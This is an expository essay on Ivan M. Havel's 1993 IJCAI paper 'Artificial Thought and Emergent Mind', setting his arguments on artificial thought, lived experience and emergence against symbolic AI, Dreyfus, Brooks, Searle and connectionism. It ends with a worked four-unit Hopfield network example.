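# Ivan M. Havel's "Artificial Thought and Emergent Mind" (1993)

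## The 1993 paper and the dispute over symbolic AI

"Artificial Thought and Emergent Mind" is a nine-page paper by Ivan M. Havel (1938–2021), a Czech computer scientist and philosopher. Havel presented it as an invited talk at the 1993 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), the field's main international conference, in Chambéry, France. Artificial thought refers to the processes that people build to reproduce or imitate thinking. An emergent mind is one that arises in a system of many interacting parts, such as a brain, and cannot be reduced to the behaviour of those parts. Both ideas bear on an old dispute among AI researchers and their critics over whether a machine can think by applying rules to symbols or whether thinking depends on something that rules and symbols leave out.

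The paper is on pages 758–766 of the first of two proceedings volumes, which Ruzena Bajcsy edited for Morgan Kaufmann, according to dblp's *13th IJCAI 1993* (1993), an entry in a computer science bibliography. IJCAI's *Proceedings of the Thirteenth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (1993) contain nine papers by invited speakers. Havel, who represented the Center for Theoretical Study in Prague, wrote the only one with "thought" or "mind" in its title. Several of the others concern particular machines or techniques, such as a paper by Hirochika Inoue of the University of Tokyo on robots that use vision and one by Jeffrey Rosenschein of the Hebrew University on negotiation between programs. The Center seems to have also issued Havel's paper separately, since the bibliography of a Czech book, *Pojednání o lidském myšlení II* ("A Treatise on Human Thinking"), lists it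 as a Prague publication of 1993.

Havel came to the subject from computer science. The Center for Theoretical Study's *Extended Curriculum Vitae* records an engineering degree in Prague in 1966 and a doctorate at Berkeley in 1971. His thesis, on "strict deterministic languages", belongs to formal language theory, the study of sets of strings generated by exact rules and recognised by simple machines. Back in Prague, he applied logic to robots. Philosophie.ch's *Ivan M. Havel*, a short bibliography, lists "A Logical Theory of Robot Problem Solving", which he and Olga Štěpánková published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1976. The title of his *Artificial Intelligence: A Lesson in Human Self-Understanding* (1986) already shows his interest in what people can learn about themselves from AI. He worked as a programmer for most of the 1980s and hosted discussion groups in his apartment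 under police harassment. He became director of the Center in 1990, after the communist regime fell.

A year before Chambéry, Havel lectured at a summer school in Prague. His paper *Artificial Intelligence and Connectionism* (Havel, 1992) discusses the philosophical implications of connectionism, the approach that models thinking with networks of many simple, neuron-like units. It appeared in the summer school's collected lectures, Mařík, Štěpánková and Trappl's *Advanced Topics in Artificial Intelligence* (1992).

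Havel drew on both papers in a much longer Czech study, *Přirozené a umělé myšlení jako filosofický problém*, which he finished in 1999. Charles University's records date its publication to 2001 and give its English title as *Natural and artificial thought as a philosophical problem*. In a footnote, Havel writes that he drew on earlier works, sometimes reusing pieces of their text, and names those of 1988, 1992, 1993 and 1998 in particular. He does not mark which passages came from which. The account of Havel's argument here rests mainly on this study, so its wording dates from 1999. Some of the argument is certainly older, since Romportl (2007), in *Umělé myšlení a kauzální paradox emergentních systémů*, credits Havel's definitions of emergence to the 1993 and 2001 texts together.

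Havel distinguishes four motives for doing AI: engineering, which he thought dominant at the time; curiosity about how mental processes work; interest in the mathematics; and playfulness. He writes for those motivated by curiosity. He warns off readers who want proven results, because he thinks a philosopher's job is to frame questions and examine their assumptions.

### Rules applied to symbols

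Symbolic AI treats thinking as the use of rules to manipulate symbols that stand for things. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Critique of Connectionism and the Brain as Basis* (2023) traces the approach to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College and credits its early energy to the arrival of computers, which let researchers model cognitive processes explicitly. Havel calls it traditional AI, and remarks that such a young field already had a traditional school.

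A small example shows the method. A robot stands in a hall and has to reach an office behind a closed door. The programmer writes the situation as IN(robot, hall) and CLOSED(door), and the goal as IN(robot, office). Two rules describe the available actions:

- *Open* requires IN(robot, hall) and CLOSED(door). It replaces CLOSED(door) with OPEN(door).
- *Go through* requires IN(robot, hall) and OPEN(door). It replaces IN(robot, hall) with IN(robot, office).

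The program works backward from the goal, IN(robot, office). Only *go through* produces it, and *go through* requires OPEN(door). Only *open* produces OPEN(door), and its requirements already hold. So the plan is to open the door and then go through it. The program would find the same plan if "Q7" replaced "door" throughout, because the procedure doesn't depend on what a door is. The people who chose the notation supply the connection with real doors. This fits Havel's definition of symbols as objects that carry an agreed meaning.

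Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, turned this method into a general claim in their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976. They called a machine that builds, stores and transforms such expressions a physical symbol system, and hypothesised that being one is both sufficient and necessary for general intelligence. The sufficiency claim is that a large enough symbol system, suitably organised, can act intelligently across the range of tasks that people handle. The necessity claim is that anything with general intelligence, including a human being, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. Newell and Simon offered both as empirical claims that the behaviour of programs and people could refute. A working robot without symbols would weaken the necessity claim but would not affect the sufficiency claim.

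The conference's contents list shows how much of the field still worked this way in 1993. Of the 104 contributed papers in the first volume, 56 fall under automated reasoning or knowledge representation, and seven sessions dealt with theorem proving alone. However, the volumes are arranged alphabetically by topic, so the first overstates the share of logic in the whole. The second has 36 papers on machine learning, but six of those concern inductive logic programming, in which a program learns logical rules from examples. Eight papers are listed under "Neural Networks", two of them in a session called "Neural Networks and Symbolic AI". In 1999, Havel still described the traditional approach as the prevailing one.

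Havel argues that logical reasoning is the human achievement closest to mechanical procedure, so it is unsurprising that AI's most serious theory grew up around formal logic. But he considers it rash to treat success there as evidence for artificial thinking in general. In his view, reasoning that logic can formalise is only a "surface" expression of the mind, and a program that generates formal proofs does little to explain how a mathematician discovers a proof or understands one on reading it.

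Havel was just as careful with an argument from the other side, the philosopher J. R. Lucas's 1961 claim that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows no machine can simulate the human mind. Havel restates the argument in terms of a program that answers yes or no to questions about arithmetic, or gives no answer. The program accepts the axioms, respects logical consequence and never contradicts itself. A question counts as answerable if a human being could in principle answer it correctly. In Havel's loose paraphrase, Gödel's theorem implies that for every such program there is some answerable question it cannot answer. This rules out a single program that answers all the answerable questions. It does not show that there is some answerable question that every program fails to answer, because the order of "every" and "some" matters. Once the troublesome question is known, a programmer can build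 its answer into a slightly better machine, which will then fail on a different question. Havel grants human beings the modest advantage of being able, metaphorically, to glimpse the whole endless series at once. He adds that people have similar blind spots, and invites the reader to try answering the question "Will you answer this question incorrectly?"

### Dreyfus: skill and background

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, attacked symbolic AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) without relying on mathematical logic. By the book's third version, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992), he was treating the approach as a research programme in decline. He argued on several grounds that rules cannot capture the understanding people bring to ordinary situations.

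One ground is a regress. A rule does not specify when it applies, so a further rule is needed, which has the same problem. People escape the regress because at some point they simply know how to go on, which is a practical skill. Another ground is relevance. In the example above, the robot should not open the door if someone is asleep behind it, if the paint is wet, or if the fire alarm means that everyone is leaving. A person sees at once which of these matters, against a background of bodily experience and shared custom that nobody has written out as a list of facts. Dreyfus thought that nobody could, because each fact would need its own background to make sense.

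Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, added an account of how people learn. A beginner at driving or chess follows explicit rules. An expert sees what to do and falls back on rules only when something goes wrong. If that is right, a programmer who extracts rules from experts recovers the ones they used as novices. The brothers' essay "Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain", which contrasted the symbolic programme with the neural one, appeared in the winter 1988 special issue of *Daedalus* on artificial intelligence. The same issue included Daniel Hillis's "Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior", so the idea of an emergent mind was in circulation well before Havel used it in his title at Chambéry. Havel knew this literature, as a footnote in the Czech study directs readers to the 1979 edition of Dreyfus's book and to Stephen Graubard's 1988 collection, the book version of the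 *Daedalus* issue.

Supporters of symbolic AI had an explanation for expertise. Simon and William Chase reported in 1973 that chess masters reconstruct positions from real games far better than weaker players do, but have almost no advantage when the pieces are placed at random. They concluded that a master has stored a vast number of familiar patterns. On this view, intuition is fast recognition, a program can implement it as a large set of pattern-response pairs, and experts' inability to state any rules shows only that the process is unconscious. This is a fair reply to the argument from learning, but it does much less to answer the one about relevance, because chess patterns come from a small, closed world.

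To deal with relevance, logicians such as John McCarthy turned to default reasoning. A default rule for the robot might be that if the door is closed and nothing indicates otherwise, the robot can open it. If told that the door is locked, the program withdraws that conclusion. Ordinary deduction never does this, because extra premises cannot invalidate a valid proof. IJCAI-93 had two sessions on default logics, and McCarthy's "Notes on Formalizing Context" appeared in another session. Default rules can handle exceptions that somebody has anticipated, but the program must still check the right facts to establish that "nothing indicates otherwise", and picking out those facts was the problem Dreyfus had originally raised.

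Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, conceded in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990) that everyday reality is too disorderly for universally valid axioms and that common sense relies largely on analogy and approximation. He still defended symbolic methods for other work, such as systematic search and managing subgoals that interfere with one another, which he thought the simple networks of the day could not do.

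Later events supported Dreyfus on the narrower point. *The New Associationism* (2026) judges that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, has finally fulfilled connectionism's promise. These systems learn their skills from examples, without a programmer's list of facts about doors. They also run on ordinary digital computers, so their success is evidence against the broader reading of Dreyfus's title, that no computer can do these things.

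### Brooks: robots without a central model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made his case against symbolic AI by building robots. He denied that intelligent behaviour needs a central symbolic model of the world that a planner consults before the robot moves. In 1991, two years before the Chambéry conference, he received IJCAI's Computers and Thought Award and gave a lecture there titled "Intelligence Without Reason". A companion paper, "Intelligence without Representation", appeared the same year.

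Brooks's alternative, the subsumption architecture, stacks simple controllers that all run at the same time. In an early robot, the lowest layer took sonar readings and steered away from anything close. A second layer made the robot wander, and a third picked out distant places and headed for them. Each layer had its own short path from sensing to action, and a higher layer could override the signals of a lower one. The layers shared no map, in keeping with Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model. Such a robot would get past a door by heading for the gap its sensors registered. If somebody shut the door, the robot would turn aside, and it would have no stored statement about the door to correct.

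He had two main reasons. Evolution took far longer to produce animals that move and perceive well than to get from those animals to human reasoning, which suggested to him that moving and perceiving are the hard part. He also argued that people had done this hard part in advance for the symbolic programs. A programmer who writes CLOSED(door) has already picked a door out of the visual clutter and decided that the relevant fact is that it is closed.

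David Kirsh replied in 1991 that this kind of control suits activities that the immediate surroundings can guide, but that much human activity involves planning for next week, reasoning about absent things and comparing alternatives that never happen. He argued that these require concepts, and therefore representations. His objection concerns how far the method extends, and nothing Brooks had built by 1993 came close to answering it. Alonso Vera and Simon claimed in 1993 that Brooks's robots were symbol systems after all, since internal signals stood for features of the environment and governed what the robots did. This preserves Newell and Simon's claim that intelligence requires a symbol system, but makes it much weaker, because if any sensor signal that guides behaviour counts as a symbol, a thermostat has symbols too and the hypothesis excludes little.

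By 1993 the disagreement had reached the conference's ordinary programme, where Kevin Knight presented "Are Many Reactive Agents Better Than a Few Deliberative Ones?" One passage in Havel's paper is close to Brooks's views, though it does not name him. Havel observes that most AI experiments aim at one narrow ability, such as chess or theorem proving, whereas versatility is essential to what we mean by intelligence. He sees robotics as the best prospect for combining these separate abilities, because a robot is situated and "embodied", in contact with a real environment instead of a virtual one.

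## Artificial thought and lived experience

Havel accepted that computers can multiply, play chess and answer questions about stories, sometimes better than people, but he asked whether this amounts to thinking as a person experiences it. Dreyfus and Brooks had instead criticized symbolic AI for what its programs could not do.

He starts with the word "artificial". People speak of artificial lakes, kidneys and flowers but not of artificial spectacles, because the word suits only things that can also occur naturally. In his account, calling something artificial requires at least three conditions:

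- There is a natural original that allows duplication.
- A person or team intends to produce a duplicate.
- They carry out that intention in a purposeful process.

In artificial thought, the original is human thinking, perceiving or deciding, and the duplicate is, for example, a running program. The makers must also have a clear idea of the result beforehand, which Havel calls a project. If he drummed his fingers on a computer keyboard, believing it to be a piano, and by luck typed a program that could think, or if a cat did so by walking across the keys, he would not call the result artificial thought.

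Jan Romportl, an AI researcher in Pilsen, applied these conditions to harder cases in a chapter of Benediktová Větrovcová, Brabec and colleagues' Czech collection *Člověk v nových světech* ("Man in New Worlds", 2012). People plant a forest on purpose, and the young saplings may well count as artificial. Generations later, almost everything that makes it a forest has come from sources other than human work. A couple may likewise intend to have a child, but the child develops on its own. Both cases involve an intention, but the purposeful process covers only the first steps.

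Romportl's most difficult case is a "golem", a copy of a human being that a future machine assembles cell by cell. Somebody intends the copy and controls the whole process, so it is artificial by Havel's conditions. Romportl says it will always be artificial to its maker, but once it exists it is a natural human being in its own right.

Havel takes a distinction from the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher. An artificial lake is artificial only in its origin and may be indistinguishable from a natural one, whereas an artificial flower is artificial in what it is, because it is made of foreign material. The golem resembles the lake, but Havel groups artificial thought with the flower. His conclusions about thinking programs therefore do not necessarily apply to a rebuilt brain.

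Romportl would drop the condition about a natural original. He thinks defining the artificial through the natural is circular, because the natural needs a definition too, and he adds that a computer hardly imitates anything in nature. These objections are a problem for a general theory of artefacts, but a smaller one for artificial thought, because thinking does have a natural original.

### Performance and experience

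A project needs a specification that describes the desired properties from the outside, clearly enough that the makers could hand the job to someone else. Havel therefore divides every mental process into a performance component, which an observer can describe from outside, and a phenomenal component, which the subject experiences.

Havel uses chess to illustrate the two components of an activity. A player moves pieces according to exact rules, which a programmer can specify, but also enjoys the game and longs to win. Each activity has both components, so the division is not one between calculating activities and emotional ones. People rarely separate the components in practice, and Havel admits that doing so is mostly a theoretical exercise. It is easiest with routine work such as long multiplication, where the experience may be no more than passively noticing what one is doing.

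Havel holds that pain, unlike a fear of snakes, is not about anything, and that we cannot assign it a performance component. When his head aches, no neurologist could persuade him that it doesn't, but he can only believe or doubt that someone else has a headache. He also cites Hilary Putnam's examples of a hardened Spartan who never shows pain and an actor who fakes it perfectly.

These examples show that pain and its outward signs can occur without each other, but not that pain has no outward effects. Pain usually makes people pull away, protect the injury and avoid the cause next time, and an engineer could specify all of this behavior for a robot. Havel's claim about pain is therefore too strong. His division still applies, because the engineer could specify this behavior completely without mentioning that anything hurts.

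### Three routes to the mind

Havel thinks the study of the mind needs three complementary methods: inner experience, natural science and artificial modelling.

Inner experience is the most direct kind of experience. People know from their own case what words such as "wanting" and "dreaming" refer to, which is why they understand one another without proof. A listener can agree with a description of wanting but cannot verify it. Havel also distinguishes living through an experience from introspection, in which a person steps back and observes himself, necessarily a little later. Someone beside himself with joy is not observing the joy. In Havel's view, psychologists who rejected introspection as unscientific still depended on inner experience because they had no other source for their concepts.

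Natural science studies behaviour or the brain. Havel lists what neurobiologists knew in the 1990s, from ion channels to the brain's functional regions, and complains that they still could not relate this knowledge to thinking. He asks whether the thought he has just written down arose as a by-product of some event in his brain, or the event as a by-product of the thought. Neuropsychology tries to connect findings about the brain and behaviour, but it observes both from the outside.

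AI uses artificial modelling. The modeller chooses a level of description, which Havel calls the basic level of analogy, below which the model need not resemble the original. If the basic level in a model of brain tissue is the neuron, each artificial neuron must respond as a real one does, but it can consist of circuits or lines of code.

Havel distinguishes faithful models, which improve as they share more properties with the original, from metaphorical ones, which are also informative where they differ from it. He considers metaphorical models especially important for the mind. A chess program that searches millions of positions, for instance, shows that strong play does not require choosing moves as humans do. Modelling can thus show which processes are enough for a given performance, but not what the model experiences, if anything.

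### What the argument supports

Havel's case that computational models leave experience out can be laid out in five steps:

1. Making something artificially means carrying out a project.
2. A project must describe the properties of its product from the outside.
3. Nobody knows how to describe a subject's experience in that way.
4. A project for artificial thinking can therefore cover only the performance component.
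5. A model can meet its entire specification, and match human performance, while the specification leaves experience out.

The steps are coherent, and the argument depends mostly on the third. But the conclusion is about what designers can specify, so it is weaker than two other claims that are easy to read into it.

Even if people cannot specify experience, a model might still have it, because people often bring about things they could not specify, as parents do. Havel recognises that something can develop spontaneously in a suitable medium prepared by people, even if they could not have described it in advance. In his strict usage, the result would not be artificial, because it would have arisen "naturally" in an artificial medium, rather like a forest. He calls it a big question, conceptual and perhaps also empirical, whether experience could arise in this way.

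The other claim is that nobody could know whether the model has experience. Havel supports this by saying that he can judge another person's experience only from behaviour and speech. But this applies to people as much as to machines, and he draws no special conclusion about computers from it. He does conclude that nobody can build experience on demand.

Havel doesn't always keep to this. He writes that the components of computer models of consciousness may correlate with features of our experience but otherwise have nothing in common with real experiencing. That is a claim about the models themselves, and the argument from specification does not support it.

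Havel is more cautious about philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that are just like people but experience nothing. David Chalmers argued in 1996 that a world of them is logically possible, so consciousness must be something beyond the physical facts. Havel doubts that such a world could otherwise match ours. If words had meanings there at all, they could not all mean what ours do, because nobody could be sincere or pretend, and a lie would be no different from an untruth. These doubts make it harder for him to assume that performance could stay exactly the same without experience. They do not commit him to the view that computers can be conscious, because a zombie copies a person's whole physical make-up and a program does not.

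The argument in this form comes from the 1999 study, and it is uncertain how much of it Havel had already presented at Chambéry. Romportl traces the definitions of emergence to the 1993 paper but credits the conditions for artificiality only to Havel's 2001 and 2007 texts.

### The Turing test and the Chinese room

Alan Turing's 1950 test measures only performance. As Havel describes it, a machine sits in one room and a person in another, and both claim to be the person. An experimenter questions them and tries to work out which is which. Turing asked whether the experimenter would do as well, on average, as in a game with a man in one room and a woman in the other.

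Havel finds the Turing test popular but not very instructive. It takes no account of the processes inside the machine, let alone experience. The result depends on the experimenter's ingenuity, which nobody can formalise. The test also measures the peculiar skill of pretending not to be a machine.

Machines have since become good at the Turing test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges who held five-minute text conversations with a person and a program took GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona. This result does not answer Havel's objections, because he already considered the test a feasible experiment and objected that passing it would mean little.

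John Searle's Chinese room (1980) is an argument against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program really has a mind. Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but he uses a huge English manual to work out which Chinese characters to hand out in response to those that come in. The manual is a transcription of a program for conversing well in Chinese, so a native speaker outside notices nothing odd. Searle still understands no Chinese, and a computer running the same program does nothing more than he does, so he sees no reason to credit it with understanding.

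The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the system, and the man and manual together may understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that if the man memorised the manual, the whole system would be inside him, and he would still not understand a word of Chinese.

Havel sympathises with Searle's aim but finds the argument less convincing than Searle does. He calls the man in the room John, to distinguish him from Searle. His main observation is that John stands in for the computer's central processor, not the whole computer. John understands the English instructions, knows what he is doing and testifies that he understands no Chinese, none of which is expected of a processor. Havel questions whether someone with such a small job is competent to testify about the whole computer.

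In a variation, Havel supposes that John simulates some of the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. John would understand nothing, but that wouldn't mean the speaker didn't either. If understanding emerges in a system as a whole, John's failure to notice it while he manipulates symbols doesn't prove that the computer lacks it. This weakens Searle's answer to the systems reply, because a memorised manual might support an understanding that John has no access to. Havel also reports a related objection by Daniel Dennett, that a program able to hold such conversations would need so much data, with so many internal connections, that genuine understanding might emerge at a higher level.

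Neither objection shows that the computer understands. Havel argues that people in the debate use "understand" in two ways. John knows in the first person that he does not understand Chinese, whereas observers judge the computer in the third person, by its answers or its program. A consistent believer in strong AI would have to disregard John's testimony, because it reports an experience and the theory covers only performance. Searle considers first-person reports essential, so the two sides disagree about what counts as evidence of understanding.

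Havel attributes part of the trouble to thought experiments in general. People who devise them describe an imagined situation and take the rest of the world for granted, but they never consider some things. He calls this neglected area the coherence gap. It includes the differences between John and a processor, and he finds it in the zombie world too.

### The functionalist reply

Functionalists reject the third step of Havel's argument. They define a mental state by its causal role, that is, its relations to sensory inputs, behaviour and other mental states. On this view, pain is whatever state is typically caused by injury and in turn causes distress and avoidance. A complete description of that role would leave out nothing about pain. Havel compares the idea to money or a carburettor, which are defined by what they do rather than what they are made of. A mind could then run on neurons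 or transistors, much as one program runs on different computers.

Ned Block tried to show in 1978 that this leads to absurdity. In Havel's adaptation, the soldiers of the Chinese army stand in long rows, one soldier per bit, and carry out an algorithm for thinking by moving from place to place. Whose thinking would it be? Havel grants that the oddity of this picture is not a refutation. A critic would have to prove that mental states cannot appear at the level of the whole army. He expects that any such states would be nothing like ours, because they would operate in a completely different environment.

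Havel's more substantial complaint is that functionalism explains too little. A theory that describes only causal roles at one level cannot identify which lower-level features, such as the chemistry of neurons, a mind needs. Functionalists would answer that a mind needs no particular lower-level features, as long as something fills the roles.

Chalmers rejects their definition of experience, but an argument he gave in the mid-1990s supports them on this point. In his thought experiment, a surgeon replaces a person's neurons one by one with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes, and he goes on describing vivid colours. If his experience were fading, he would be badly wrong about it while reasoning normally in every other respect. Chalmers thinks this implausible and concludes that, in the actual world, the same fine-grained organisation brings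 the same experience. The argument covers neuron-for-neuron copies, so it doesn't directly support the claim that a program has experience if it produces similar answers with a different organisation.

Jiří Wiedermann, a computer scientist in Prague, proposed a more specific design in the late 1990s. His "cogitoid" is a mathematical model of a learning system that stores concepts and the associations between them. Its responses depend on its history, and it can form abstractions, recall things by association and learn causal connections. In 1999 Wiedermann argued that suitable training would gradually give a cogitoid a concept of itself and a rudimentary consciousness, then language and full consciousness. He used a thought experiment to argue that a properly trained cogitoid could in principle pass the Turing test.

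Havel grouped an earlier paper by Wiedermann, from 1997, with similar work by Leslie Valiant and N. G. de Bruijn. He welcomed such models as examples of the modelling route but doubted that they dealt with experience. He took his details from de Bruijn, who treated attention as a window of activity moving over a distributed memory, and self-awareness as a system monitoring itself. Havel thought these efforts addressed "easy" problems of consciousness, perhaps the easiest. Chalmers uses that term for questions about how a system carries out functions such as attention. The "hard" problem is why any experience accompanies those functions.

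Even a cogitoid that did everything Wiedermann predicted would have demonstrated only performance by Havel's standard. Wiedermann's supporters could fairly ask what further evidence a machine might offer, since Havel names none. Other people could not offer such evidence by that standard either.

### Enaction

Havel's clearest limit on what machines can do comes from a different line of thought that sets experience aside. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argued in *The Embodied Mind* (1991) that a living thing shapes its world as it acts and perceives according to the body it has. On this view, which they called enaction, a mind does not represent a ready-made world. Havel adopts the idea as the *zjednávací princip* and explains his choice of word in a footnote. The Czech verb *jednat* means "to act" and *zjednat* roughly "to bring about", so the pair resembles "act" and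 "enact".

Varela and his colleagues asked how to tell when a cognitive system is working properly, and Havel repeats their answers. For symbolic AI, the symbols must represent the world suitably and the processing must solve the given task. For connectionism, the network's emergent properties must correspond to a cognitive skill. On the enactive view, a system works when it becomes part of an existing world, as a young animal does, or shapes a new one, as an evolving species does. Symbolic AI and connectionism both rely on an outside observer who already knows what the world is like. Havel objects that other species live in worlds unlike ours, and nobody would call those worlds mistaken.

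Havel concludes that no robot could ever imitate a human being completely. Its designers could give it a model of the human world, but the better the model, the worse it would suit the robot's own body and history. Or they could let the robot enact a world for itself, which Brooks's robots came closest to doing. The robot would then have a world of its own, as people do, but that world would differ radically from theirs, and the difference would show in its behaviour.

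This limit concerns complete resemblance, so success at a particular task does not refute it. But language models raise a possibility that Havel did not consider. They learned from what people had written, rather than from a model of the human world that designers wrote by hand or from moving around in that world. In a text conversation, the judge never sees a body.

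## The mind as an emergent phenomenon

Havel left open whether experience could arise by itself in a medium that people had prepared. He calls a property emergent if it arises in this way at a higher level of a complex system.

The term "emergence" is much older than AI. G. H. Lewes used it in the mid-nineteenth century and C. Lloyd Morgan in the early twentieth, in debates about evolution. They wanted to explain living things neither as mere mechanisms nor by purposes. For them, emergence happened over time, as when life appeared in a way nobody could have predicted from what came before. In Havel's account, the emphasis has since moved from time to levels, meaning the way many interacting parts produce something that the parts lack. He writes that five molecules do not explain why a liquid flows and that five democrats do not make a democracy.

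Romportl's *Umělé myšlení a kauzální paradox emergentních systémů* credits two definitions to Havel's texts of 1993 and 2001:

- **Ontological:** a phenomenon occurs naturally at one level, but something prevents its reduction to the corresponding lower level.
- **Epistemic:** a property specified by a theory T1 has real instances, and these accompany instances of some property defined in a reducing theory T2, but the T1 property does not reduce to any property of T2.

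The ontological definition concerns the world and the epistemic one concerns theories about it, a division that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* also makes. Havel took the epistemic definition from the philosopher Patricia Churchland's 1986 book *Neurophilosophy*. Suppose T1 is everyday psychology and T2 is neurobiology. Fear has real instances, and certain brain activity accompanies them. Fear is emergent if no neurobiological property, however complicated, amounts to being afraid. The temperature of a gas is not emergent in this sense, because it reduces to the average energy of the molecules' motion.

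Elsewhere in the Czech study, Havel uses "emergent" more loosely. He applies it to a snowflake's symmetry, a punch and an avalanche, because each results from the behaviour of smaller things but is not easy, perhaps not even possible, to describe or predict in terms of them. This usage is much broader than either definition because "not easy" is enough.

Havel's emergentist thesis is that mental states and processes can be conceived as emergent phenomena at some higher level of a sufficiently complex dynamic system. This wording comes from the later study, which is the only text Romportl cites for the thesis. Havel may therefore have put it differently at Chambéry.

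Havel claims very little when he says that the mind "can be conceived as" an emergent phenomenon, because he is recommending a way of thinking about the mind, which no observation could refute. He therefore also states a "strong connectionist thesis", which replaces "can be conceived as" with "are" and requires the underlying system to be connectionist. If this thesis is true, nothing without a connectionist network has a mind.

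### Networks and levels

Connectionism gave the emergentist thesis a concrete example. In Havel's description, the activity of each unit in a network depends on the activity of the units connected to it. Each connection has a weight that determines how strongly one unit affects another. The weights change in response to past activity, but much more slowly than the activity levels do. The rules for single units are easy to understand and the same throughout the network, but the behaviour of the whole network may be hard to predict or explain.

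In 1982, the physicist John Hopfield made such networks open to mathematical study by applying methods from statistical physics. The activities of all the units at a given moment define a point in an abstract space, and the network's history is a path through that space. Many paths lead to the same resting place, called an attractor. Havel compares the possible kinds of path to fixed ideas, hesitation before a decision, and ambiguous pictures that people see first one way and then the other. In 1986, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky asked whether networks have freezing points, as water does, and likened freezing to the moment when disordered thoughts crystallise into an idea. These comparisons suggest hypotheses, but resemblance is weak evidence that two processes are the same.

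The evidence from memory was stronger. A network stores what it learns as small changes to many weights, and the records of different memories overlap. This fits the observation that local brain damage often impairs memory only slightly, which is hard to explain if each memory has its own place in the brain.

Connectionism also offered a way around the limits of an engineering project, because the designer specifies only the units and how they learn, and leaves the higher level to develop. Havel asks whether symbolic reasoning could arise by itself in such a network, whether designers could produce it deliberately, and whether they could also produce processes they could not describe beforehand. He thought connectionism would be clearly superior to traditional AI if they could do all of this. In terms of performance, they can, since language models write programs and follow arguments, and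 nobody could have written out the rules for what they do.

Havel sees no reason to stop at two levels. He is interested in an early model of Smolensky's with "knowledge atoms", explicit units that stand for patterns scattered across the connections of a network. The atoms have their own activity and connections, so they form a second network above the original. Repeating this step would give a hierarchy, with something like neurons at the bottom and something like the symbolic structures of traditional AI at the top. Havel suggests that reduction might work only between levels that are very close together. These reductions would have to be approximate, because exact reductions from each level to the next would combine into a reduction from top to bottom.

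### Smolensky against Fodor and Pylyshyn

Smolensky thought that symbolic rules describe the mind only approximately, much as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. An exact account would describe the mind at the level of the network. Havel finds this position incompatible with Newell and Simon's claim that a symbol system is sufficient for general intelligence. For a strong connectionist, an ordinary computer running a symbolic program lacks something essential, because no network underlies the program.

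Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn published the best-known attack on connectionism in 1988. They observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this property systematicity and explained it by saying that both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, like sentences. A network that represents each thought with a single unit could be capable of one thought without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionist networks cannot explain systematicity unless their representations have parts, and that networks with such representations are just a way of building a symbol system, so the psychology is still symbolic.

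Smolensky replied that a network can represent structure without containing symbols as separate pieces. In a simplified version of his method, John is the pair of numbers (2, 1) and Mary is the pair (1, 2). To represent "X loves Y", the network sets the activities of two units to X + Y and those of two others to X − Y. "John loves Mary" becomes (3, 3, 1, −1), and "Mary loves John" becomes (3, 3, −1, 1). Adding the two halves of the first representation and dividing by two gives (2, 1), so the lover is John, even though none of the four units alone represents him.

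Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that if John's pair is not actually present in the network, it cannot cause anything there. They argued that only the four activities have effects, so John's pair cannot explain how the system behaves. They added that a designer could just as easily build an unsystematic network, whereas human thought seems to be necessarily systematic. Smolensky had answered the claim that networks must either lack structure or contain ordinary symbols by showing that they can be systematic, but he had not shown why minds always are. Later work on training networks has partly addressed this problem. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in 2023 that a network trained on a long series of small made-up languages matched people in combining new words systematically. That makes experience a possible source of systematicity, which Fodor and Pylyshyn had attributed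 to the mind's architecture.

This dispute bears on emergence. If Smolensky is right, "John" is a useful term for describing the network as a whole, although no single part corresponds to it. However, a simple calculation recovers John from the activities, so the term still reduces to them.

### A four-unit memory

A Hopfield network of four units is small enough for a full test of the definitions. This example does not come from Havel. Each unit has the value 1 or −1, and the network stores the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1). The weight between two units is the product of their stored values, so it is 1 if the values match and −1 if they differ. No unit is connected to itself. To update a unit, one multiplies every other unit's value by the connecting weight and adds the results. The unit becomes 1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative.

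Suppose the network starts at (1, 1, 1, −1), a damaged copy in which the second unit is wrong. That unit's weights to the first, third and fourth units are −1, −1 and 1, so it receives

(−1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) + (1 × −1) = −3.

It flips to −1, which restores the pattern. The other units would not have flipped even if they had updated first, because their inputs of 1, 1 and −1 match their values. Once the pattern is restored, each unit receives three times its stored value, so no unit flips again.

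Hopfield explained why this works by defining an "energy" for the network. The energy is the negative of the sum, over all pairs of units, of the two units' values multiplied by the weight between them. In the example, it falls from 0 to −6. Hopfield proved that if the connections are symmetric, updating one unit at a time never raises the energy, so the network must settle.

Four units have only 16 possible states, few enough to work out what happens to each. The stored pattern is stable, and the four states that differ from it in one unit end there. The reverse pattern, (−1, 1, −1, 1), is also stable and attracts its own four near-copies, although nobody stored it. The other six states can end at either pattern, depending on which unit updates first. Even if the extra memory is surprising, it follows from the weights, because reversing both values in a pair leaves their product unchanged.

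Recall in this network is not emergent in the ontological sense, because nothing prevents its reduction to the behaviour of the units. To apply the epistemic definition, let T1 be a theory of memory, with terms such as "cue" and "recall", and let T2 be the update rule. Recall does occur in the network, and changes in the units accompany it. But T2 can define recall too. The network recalls a pattern when the update rule takes it from a damaged copy to that pattern and keeps it there. Recall therefore reduces to T2, so it is not emergent in the epistemic sense either.

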